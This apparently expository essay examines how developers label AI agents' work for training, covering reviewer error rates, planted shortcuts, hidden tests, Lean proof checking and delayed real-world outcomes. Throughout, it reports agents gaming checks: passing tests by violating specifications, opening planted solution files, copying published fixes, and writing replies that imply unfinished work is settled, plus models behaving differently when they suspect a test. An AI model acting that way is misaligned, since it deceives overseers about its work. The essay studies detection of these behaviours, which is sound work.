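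The label error rate affects how far the developer can trust the result more than it affects the cost. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% saves only about a tenth of the cost but removes nearly all the false alarms. At a rate of 20%, three out of four episodes are false alarms even when both reviewers flag them. If these less accurate labels sold for $100 each, a third less than the $150 ones, each true disagreement would cost about $9,500, and the developer would still have to pick it out from three false ones.

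An error rate of 5% is plausible for human reviewers. If two reviewers each err independently at rate e on a pass-or-fail question, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of episodes. Rosset and colleagues cite a collection of 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents on which expert annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 6%. In Sun and colleagues' project, pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of runs, which implies an error rate of about 9% before senior review. The true rates will be higher if the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

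### A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes

The $8,900 figure depends on the second reviewer being independent. If the second reviewer repeats every mistake the first one made, they will confirm all 68 flagged episodes. The developer will have spent $10,200 on a second review that adds no information, and 72% of the confirmed disagreements will be false. The cost per true disagreement still falls to about $8,400, because the second review no longer rejects any true ones. The developer may also feel more confident because the two reviewers agreed on every case.

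If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes but still has an overall error rate of 5%, about 18.5 true disagreements and 24.5 false alarms remain, so only 43% of the confirmed cases are real.

Repeated runs of the same AI judge can miss the same errors, so taking a majority vote can add cost without improving the label. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a judge three times on each record of a customer-support agent's work and took the majority verdict. This tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 records in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, and in 32 of them none of the three runs had flagged a problem.

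Careful human review can also leave errors. When senior reviewers in Sun and colleagues' project re-examined 373 candidates for a set of hard cases, they found 18 wrong labels, about 5%. A second reviewer would probably help a developer more by examining different evidence, for instance by running the database instead of rereading its code, than by repeating the first review.

### Episodes with a known outcome

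A developer can avoid most of this expense by building episodes whose true outcome is known from the start. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass is a decorrelated episode and nobody needs to review it. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set.

Another method is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni put the reference solution and the tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and used software to log every access. They collected 2,225 runs for about $2,500 in model fees, or $1.12 per run. When the prompt warned vaguely against unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol still opened the files in 14 of 88 runs. At the average price per run, each known case of cheating cost about $7.

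Comparing the $7 with the $8,900 is somewhat unfair, because the $7 leaves out the work of creating the tasks and the monitoring software. The log also records only what the agent opened, not the quality of its finished work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the task without them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues, who developed the general method, note in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) that an agent may open such a file out of curiosity.

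Developers can also plant faults in records of finished work to test the people or models that review it. Mohammadi wrote a script that handles refund requests correctly and a program that changes one step, for example by skipping the customer eligibility check. The program then replays the altered run, so the label is exact and needs no annotator. The final set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

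Each faulty run comes from a correct one, so the two can serve as a controlled comparison. One AI judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. A developer could mix similar pairs into a human reviewer's workload to measure the label error rate, instead of assuming a figure such as 5%.

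### MAADBench's cost comparison

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of labeling a trace, a record of the steps that a group of AI agents took. It compares its own system with four earlier collections, TRAIL, Who&When, MAST and AgenTracer, assuming that human time costs $20 an hour. The MAADBench system builds escape-room puzzles out of small problems with known answers, so a program can check each step.

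| Collection | Source of the labels | Estimated cost per trace |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | One person annotates for 35 minutes, then four others check for 20 minutes each | $38 |
| Who&When | Three experts label and discuss over three rounds | $9.20 |
| MAST | An AI judge, with human checks on some traces | More than $1 |
| AgenTracer | Software injects faults or replays the run with changes | Not reported |
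| MAADBench | The answers come with the generated puzzles | About $0 |

The zero is the cost of labelling one more trace after somebody has built the puzzles and the checking software. The human figures depend heavily on the assumed wage. At $100 an hour, TRAIL's 115 minutes would cost about $190 per trace. Ma and colleagues point out that labelled traces go out of date because new models fail in different ways. Their system can generate and label new traces automatically, whereas a team using human labellers would have to pay them again.

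Injected faults are nearly free only when a program can create the fault and confirm that it is one. This is harder in open-ended work. For *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of AI research agents cheating, but natural cases were too rare and too similar. They had a language model insert cheating into 128 records of real research runs and adjust the later output to match. Two other models audited each result, and people settled any disagreements.

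Such checks are necessary because models often produce unconvincing examples. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), software engineers reviewed generated records of coding agents and accepted about 81%. For the six-month research plan, a developer could have a model remove a control group from one experiment, but an expert might still have to confirm that the experiment needed one.

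### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults reveal only the kinds of error that their designers thought of. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni's software would miss an agent that cheated without opening the planted folder, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. A model's behaviour in one trap also does not predict its behaviour in another. Of four models they compared, GLM-5.2 took their planted shortcut most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

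A reviewer who catches planted faults may still miss natural ones of the same general type. Mohammadi had a language model agent handle 60 support requests and found 13 faulty runs. The agent had stopped too early in all 13. An AI judge that had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops caught only 6 of these. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the matter was settled. The fault-planting program never produced that combination.

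These episodes cannot show the natural disagreement rate either, because the designer decides how many faults to plant. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of the judge's flags could mark actual faults. To narrow that range, a developer would need many more correct runs and an estimate of how often faults occur in real work.

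The agent may also recognise that an episode is artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use, and leading models performed well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

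If an agent realises that an episode is planted, the label is still correct, but the agent's behaviour there may not be a good guide to what it does elsewhere. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut far less often after reading that it was in a benchmark, which suggests that the effect can be large. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found a weaker pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes.

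That comparison does not prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since the more obvious tests may also have had more obvious hazards. Suspicion can also make a model less careful. In one SayDo episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but guessed that it was expected to do the task and went ahead.

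## Hidden tests and machine-checked proofs

Hidden tests evaluate the agent's ordinary work, without planted faults or staged temptations. A developer pays to write them once and can then run them on every finished program at almost no cost. The hard part is deciding what to test, which gets harder as programs get larger.

### Longer programs, larger gaps

The hollow database and the lookup-table compiler both come from SpecBench. Zhao and colleagues score every finished program in it on both sets of tests and subtract one result from the other:

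gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each task also has a reference program that passes them all, so the two sets do not conflict. The gap alone does not measure quality, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some of the compilers in the experiments failed every test.

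The reference programs range from 1,500 lines of code, for a parser of a common data format, to 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. For those over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

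The trend is loose, with length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the features do. Sparser testing may also contribute, since the short tasks average one visible test for every 96 lines of the reference program and the long ones average one for every 844. Writing more visible tests for longer programs might weaken the trend.

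Some of the hidden test suites are also small. The SQL database task has 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points. That is enough to identify a database that lacks most of the required functionality, but too coarse to rank two decent ones.

### Lack of skill or lack of a signal

A large gap can result from weak ability rather than gaming. An agent that cannot make features work together will pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones. Some evidence from SpecBench fits this explanation. Deliberate exploits were rare, and weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones even though nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests.

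Zhao and colleagues tested the explanation by adding visible tests that combined features, while keeping the hidden suite the same. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three of the 11 hidden tests. The agent evidently had the skill to connect the features but had lacked a signal that it should. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, so those agents probably lacked the skill.

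The objection changes little for a developer who only wants to know which databases work, because the database fails on combined queries whatever the reason, and the hidden tests label it correctly. The reason does affect the remedy, since more visible tests can help if the agent had too little signal but may not help if it lacked the skill.

Giving the agent more time does not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of attempts that improved the visible score but not the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100.

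Hidden tests can also miss a whole category of error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs in a widely used test suite. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The widely used suite contains only valid programs, so a developer who had used it as the hidden tests would have found no errors. A developer who forgets invalid input when writing the visible tests may easily forget it again when writing the hidden ones.

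### How an agent passed its tests

Even a well-chosen test loses its value if the agent can look up the answer. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained agents on repairs that programmers had already made to public software. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the problem. The grader runs the tests that the programmers added with their fix. The team keeps a task only if these tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. These labels take little work to obtain because the programmers have already written the tests.

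They are also sometimes wrong. Some descriptions refer to private conversations that the agent cannot read, and some tests require a spelling mistake from the original fix, so a correct solution fails. The team built an AI judge to filter out such tasks. The version that best judged whether a task's tests matched its description was right in 76% of its positive verdicts and found 87% of the positive cases. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so a developer who trusts the tests on the hardest tasks will record some good work as failure.

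In addition to the filter, which checks the task, a monitor checks what the agent does. The agent retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of the training attempts the team reviewed. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The monitor reads the full record of commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks through new attempts for shortcuts the monitor does not yet cover, and the team adds them to the monitor.

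The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-Bench, a collection of similar repair tasks. The last row of the table adds the other two versions.

| Share of attempts, averaged over the three versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
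| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, because it passed more often. The monitored model did much better in the other two rows.

The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% probably overstates the improvement. The monitor used to penalise shortcuts in training was also used to detect them in the results, so any shortcut it could not detect would appear in the first row as a clean pass. The team's introduction attributes these figures to both the task filter and the monitor, but the comparison varies only the monitor. A clean pass also doesn't establish that the project's maintainers would accept the patch.

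### An existing program as the reference

A developer doesn't need to write expected answers if a trusted program already does the same job. For the database, a script could generate random tables and queries, send them to both the agent's program and an established database, and compare the rows they return. Running ten thousand queries takes little more effort than running ten, and many will combine features in ways nobody planned. The script needs rules for ignoring harmless differences, such as row order when the query doesn't specify one.

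The agent must not have access to the reference program. The lookup-table compiler in SpecBench got its expected outputs from GCC, an established compiler installed on the same machine.

A large rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used the existing program as a reference more loosely in 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in the language Zig. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust over 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model that did the translation. Each Rust file kept the structure of its Zig original, so an AI reviewer could compare the two. Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks, is written in a third language and can run on either version. Sumner reports in a note reposted on bubbles.town that the Rust version passes the suite on all platforms.

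The agents could see the test suite, and getting every test to pass was one of their assignments, so the result has some of the weakness of any score on visible tests. But the suite was far denser than those in SpecBench and had been built up over years of work on the original. Two additional AI reviewers also examined every line, with instructions to find faults. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but released a block of memory while another part of the program still held its address.

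Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to do the rewrite by hand. The labels took little work to obtain because the old program and its tests already existed, which is true of few tasks. The old program was still an imperfect standard. Sumner wanted the rewrite because the Zig version kept producing memory errors, and a strict comparison of behaviour would have counted a repaired error as a difference. Use of the new version provides another check. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed" when Anthropic's coding tool switched to the Rust version in June.

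### What a proof checker establishes

Each test covers one case, while a proof can cover every case. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. It includes a small program, the kernel, that checks the proofs. Certifying the agent's database would go roughly as follows.

1. Somebody defines the terms in Lean: what a table is, what a query is, which rows each query should return, and what the agent's code does when it runs.
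2. Somebody writes the specification. It could state that for every query q and every set of tables D, program(q, D) = correct(q, D). The left side is what the agent's code returns, and the right side is the answer under the definitions.
3. A person or an AI writes a proof. Lean allows the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing part, which overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* demonstrates with an unfinished proof that 2 equals 2. A complete proof contains none.
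4. The kernel checks every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), describes Lean as translating an argument down to the bare axioms of mathematics and checking it there.
5. Lean lists the axioms that the proof used. This matters because an author could otherwise assume the conclusion as an extra axiom.

If all this succeeds, the specification follows from the definitions and the listed axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it looks. A confident tone, which a training grader might reward, doesn't affect the result.

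The kernel itself can have bugs. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard mentions a recent one that affected Lean's soundness (its ability to reject false proofs). There may be more. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

Lean does not check that the specification matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

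This mistake would be found quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A specification that demands too little is more dangerous. Suppose a developer specifies that every row the database returns must satisfy the query's conditions. A program that never returns any rows meets this specification, and its proof would be short. If the agent writes both the specification and the program, training on whether the kernel accepts the proof could reward it for writing similarly weak specifications, so somebody else has to write the specification before the agent starts.

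Failure to find a proof does not show that a program is wrong. Hiroki Fukui thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), he describes rebuilding the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from one further claim, and Fukui then saw that his manuscript did not prove that claim. The theorem may still be true. Similarly, an agent might build a correct database but fail to prove it correct, and the developer would get no label for that episode.

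### The price of a specification and the price of a proof

In the cost formula of the previous section, the specification is a fixed cost, because every attempt at the same task can share it. The proof is not, because each program needs its own. Write S for the cost of the specification, n for the number of attempts, P for the cost of one proof and k for the computing needed to check it. Then, if every attempt ends in a proof,

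cost per label = S/n + P + k

Suppose an expert needs 400 hours at $100 an hour to specify the database, and the agent makes 1,000 attempts. The specification costs $40,000, which adds $40 to each label. If people needed 4,000 hours to write each proof, the proof would add another $400,000 per label, and nobody would use proofs as labels in training. If an AI could write each proof for $50, a label would cost $90 plus checking, and the specification would be nearly half the cost. If the agent attempted the task only once, the specification would be almost the whole cost.

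Before AI could write long proofs, P was very high. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof had 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui's history, the referees spent years on it and declared themselves only 99% certain. In 2003 Hales started a project to convert the whole proof into a form a computer could check, and the project finished in 2014. Lean users later took from December 2020 to July 2022 to check a theorem that the mathematician Peter Scholze was himself unsure of.

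AI has shortened such work to weeks or days. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents under human supervision wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, proving a central theorem in quantum complexity theory. The stronger check also exposed errors in the published proof that human readers had missed, and the work corrected the affected side conditions and intermediate error bounds.

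Buzzard began a funded five-year project in 2024 to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had completed a formalisation in 11 days, largely on its own.

Checking a formal proof now takes little effort, even when the result is new. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, written with Claude, was released as 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library had certified it. Several independently written checkers also accepted it. Within five days, someone had rewritten the proof in about 113,000 lines.

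These results do not give a price in dollars. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents for a proof about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. That total includes finding the proof as well as writing it in Lean. Human labour and waiting time have clearly fallen.

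Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile them only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Using such a machine is a small expense for one famous theorem, but a training run might need thousands of such checks.

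It is uncertain how far the savings carry over to ordinary software. The kernel checks a proof about a database the same way as one about prime numbers. But the Riemann hypothesis takes few words to state once the right definitions exist, and mathematicians had spent years preparing those definitions. For a new database, somebody has to decide on its particular rules for missing values, conflicting updates and malformed queries.

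### What five physicists still had to judge

In autumn 2026 OpenAI brought a committee of five physicists a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Lean's kernel could check the proof without them. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were instead comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that a 1,147-page written proof had to wait while they did this.

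The comparison showed that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak", Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November. It did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, so some other theory could in principle have satisfied it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The underlying work was sound and only the specification was flawed, but the kernel would have accepted the proof of the original theorem even if the construction had been of some other theory.

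The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Proper credit was part of what the physicists wanted from the result, but no theorem about Yang–Mills theory could have expressed that requirement, and nobody would expect a proof checker to detect the omission.

People had made the same kind of judgment for the Riemann hypothesis years earlier. Alpöge's final theorem used the existing statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. After the release, people only had to use two comparison tools to confirm that the proof established exactly that statement. This helps explain why certification took a day, while the Yang–Mills committee needed weeks.

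Even the experts' statement had needed repair. Fukui describes an early version that depended on the value Lean gives to the function at a point where the function is undefined. Nobody had chosen that value deliberately, and if it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

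A clean list of axioms proves little by itself, as a contrasting case shows. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a newcomer's post on a Lean forum, offered a proof of the entire Yang–Mills problem, including a part that was still open in November 2026. Washburn described the proof's 9,250 lines as free of extra axioms and of "sorry". The final theorem states that certain objects exist and satisfy a condition whose name includes "pure" and "ym". To learn what that condition requires, a reader has to study the definitions, which build on his own framework.

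### How often the formal statement is wrong

Buzzard comes closest to measuring how often Lean code leaves out a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. The code for about 38 of these, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

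Someone who treated "comes with Lean code" as a strong label for "the main theorem is proved" would have been wrong at least 13% of the time about whether the code supported that verdict. The figure excludes any subtle mistakes in the other 252. It is not quite an error rate, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal versions were complete. It is higher than the 6% to 9% error rates that the previous section derived for people judging agents' work, but the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

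Finding such errors takes expert time, and more of it as the supporting code grows. Buzzard writes that a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the informal one easily. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

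He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a faulty definition admitted groups that do not belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so the proof's existence does not rule out that kind of mistake.

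People can still disagree about whether a formal statement matches the informal one after the proof has been checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records such a disagreement over OpenAI's fluid-flow result, which concerns a version of the equations with an outside force acting on the fluid. Nearly two weeks after the announcement, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) could find no report that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed the match. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a standing warning that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

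A proof's label error rate is therefore close to zero for whether the code meets its specification, but unknown for whether the code does what the developer intended. Rechecking the proof with another kernel reduces only the first error rate, though a few ordinary tests can help with the second. For example, if a database specification allows an empty answer to a query that should return three employees, running that query by hand against the specification will expose the mistake in minutes.

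### Which parts of the database and the plan can be specified

Most of what a small database does can be specified. The tables and the rules of the query language determine which rows a query should return, even when the query combines features. A specification in terms of rows would also correct the training grader's error in the opening example, where it failed a sound database for printing a trailing space. Survival after a power cut is harder to specify, because somebody must also describe what a disk may do when the power fails, and the proof is reliable only if that description is accurate. Speed on a real machine has to be measured. No specification that a developer could write in advance would establish whether the error messages help a confused user, or whether the users needed this kind of database at all.

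A computer can check some parts of the research plan, such as whether the budget adds up and whether any experiment needs the result of a later one. It can also check parts of the statistics. Suppose the plan is to test the results once a month, six times in all, and stop early if any test finds an effect. If each test has a probability α of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is at most 6α. Setting α at 0.83% keeps the total below 5%, and Lean could verify the argument.

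Other calculations depend on guesses about the world. To compare two groups with the usual standards of reliability, an experiment needs roughly 16/d² subjects in each, where d is the size of the effect relative to the natural variation between subjects. If the planner assumes that d is 0.5, each group needs 64 subjects. If d is really 0.25, each needs 256, and a study with 64 will probably miss the effect. A computer can check the arithmetic, but the research itself is meant to find the value of d. Fukui describes the same limit on formal checking in medicine and the social sciences, where being right depends on data and measurement as well as on argument.

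The most important parts of the plan are even harder to specify. Nobody can write down in advance, in terms a proof kernel could check, which question deserves six months of work or which surprising result should change the group's mind. An agent trained only on the checkable parts could learn to write a balanced budget and a valid stopping rule for an experiment that isn't worth running.

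## Waiting for real-world outcomes

People can better judge whether an experiment was worth running after someone has run it. A delayed outcome label is a judgment of an agent's work based on what happened after people used it. It could record whether a product sold, other scientists replicated an experiment's result, or a program was still in use a year later. The agent's choice of words doesn't affect whether an experiment works, so these labels rarely share the grader's blind spots.

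### Delay, noise, causes and scarcity

If each round of training has to wait 90 days for its outcomes, twenty successive rounds take 1,800 days, or about five years. With the six-month research plan, they would take ten years. If the developer instead starts a new round every week without waiting for earlier outcomes, all twenty sets of outcomes arrive within about 32 weeks, but each set describes an agent that is about 13 updates out of date.

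Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose good research plans succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 30%. A developer who labels every success a good plan and every failure a poor one will mislabel 40% of the good plans and 30% of the poor ones. A single outcome may therefore be less reliable than the grader. But the errors come mostly from luck, so they average out over many cases.

The number of cases can be large. The previous section used a rule of thumb for comparing two groups, which can also be written as

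n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The 16 assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For an outcome that is either success or failure, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which makes σ² about 0.25 when p is near one half. To tell a success rate of 50% from one of 55%, the developer needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600 cases for each agent, or 3,200 in all. Telling 50% from 70% takes 100 cases per agent.

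The cause of an outcome is often unclear. A database may survive because engineers quietly repaired it, and a product may sell because of its advertising. If the developer assigns jobs to two agents at random, such influences should balance out between them. Random assignment still doesn't show which of an agent's several hundred actions mattered. The simple training rule described at the start gives every action in an episode the same weight, so a success also makes the agent's mistakes in that episode more likely to recur.

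Finally, there are few outcomes to learn from. A laboratory that starts 50 six-month projects a year would need 64 years to collect 3,200 outcomes. It will mostly start projects that reviewers liked, so it will learn little about the plans they wrongly rejected.

### Early measurements in place of late ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that matters more. Doctors testing a cancer drug may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. A developer could count the faults users report in a database's first month instead of waiting a year to see whether people still use it.

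It is not enough for the surrogate to predict the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use a stricter condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Once somebody knows the surrogate and the relevant facts from before the treatment, knowing who got the treatment must add no information about the outcome. In symbols,

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

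Y is the final outcome, S the surrogate, X the earlier facts and W the treatment. The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome through a route the surrogate does not measure.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an example of this failure. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos. The drugs improved the surrogate but could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

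Training pushes an agent towards anything that improves its score, whereas nobody designed those drugs to exploit the measurement. If the reward depends on how few faults users report, an agent may learn to write a database that hides its error messages. Users will then report fewer faults even though the database is worse.

Several surrogates together may capture more of the routes to the final outcome than one does. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, which is the outcome that one would predict from the early measurements:

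index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Suppose a developer has records of many older databases. In these records, each extra 10 percentage points of users who stay past the first month predicts a 6-point higher chance that the database survives the year, and each extra fault report per week predicts a 2-point lower chance. A new agent's databases keep 10 points more of their users past the first month but get one more fault report per week. The index estimate of the new agent's effect on survival is therefore 6 − 2 = 4 points.

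The estimate is right on average if Prentice's condition and two others hold. The developer must have assigned jobs to the new agent at random, or at least be able to adjust for any differences. The early measurements must also predict survival the same way for the old and new databases. The last condition is likely to fail if the developer trains on the index. An agent could keep users by making their data hard to export, and then a high share of remaining users would no longer predict survival as it did in the old records.

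Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that had run as an experiment at four sites. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from Riverside's early results and the full records from the other three. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the effect measured over nine years. For the average employment rate, the standard error was also 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data.

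A developer cannot assume that the method will work as well for databases. A developer who has early results for the new agent but final results only for older databases cannot test whether Prentice's condition holds. Testing it requires following at least some of the new agent's work to the end. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Even a valid index estimates the average effect of changing the agent, so it is better suited to comparing two agents than to labelling a particular database.

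### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The obvious early measurement for a research plan is an expert's opinion of the idea. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such opinions match reviews of the finished work. They took 43 ideas for research on language models that experts had already rated, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing the source of the ideas.

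| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments, but lower on all of them afterwards. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is. A developer who had trained an agent on the ratings from before the experiments would have rewarded the kind of idea whose scores fell more after testing.

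The early ratings also barely predicted which ideas would do well within each group. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These figures are uncertain because there were so few projects, and disagreement among the experts would pull them towards zero even if the early ratings contained some information.

Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects saw the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI ideas had included plans for studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

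Each of the better labels required a project that took 103 hours on average, while each review of the result took under an hour. The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and each project got four or five reviews at $50 each, so a label cost about $2,900, excluding computing costs. At that price, comparing two agents on 1,600 plans each would cost around $9 million and take 330,000 hours of research. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons.

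These were small projects on prompting language models, chosen to fit into three months. The final label was still an opinion, though a better-informed one, and did not record whether anyone later used the method. Si and colleagues considered AI agents too unreliable to run such experiments in 2025, but hope that they eventually will. Agents have improved a lot since, but a developer who used them would still have to check that they had run the experiments honestly.

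### Outcomes that have already happened

A developer can avoid the wait by using past events the agent does not know about. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply thousands of questions with recorded answers. The developer picks a question, lets the agent read only what was available before a chosen date, and asks for a probability. The usual penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the agent's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

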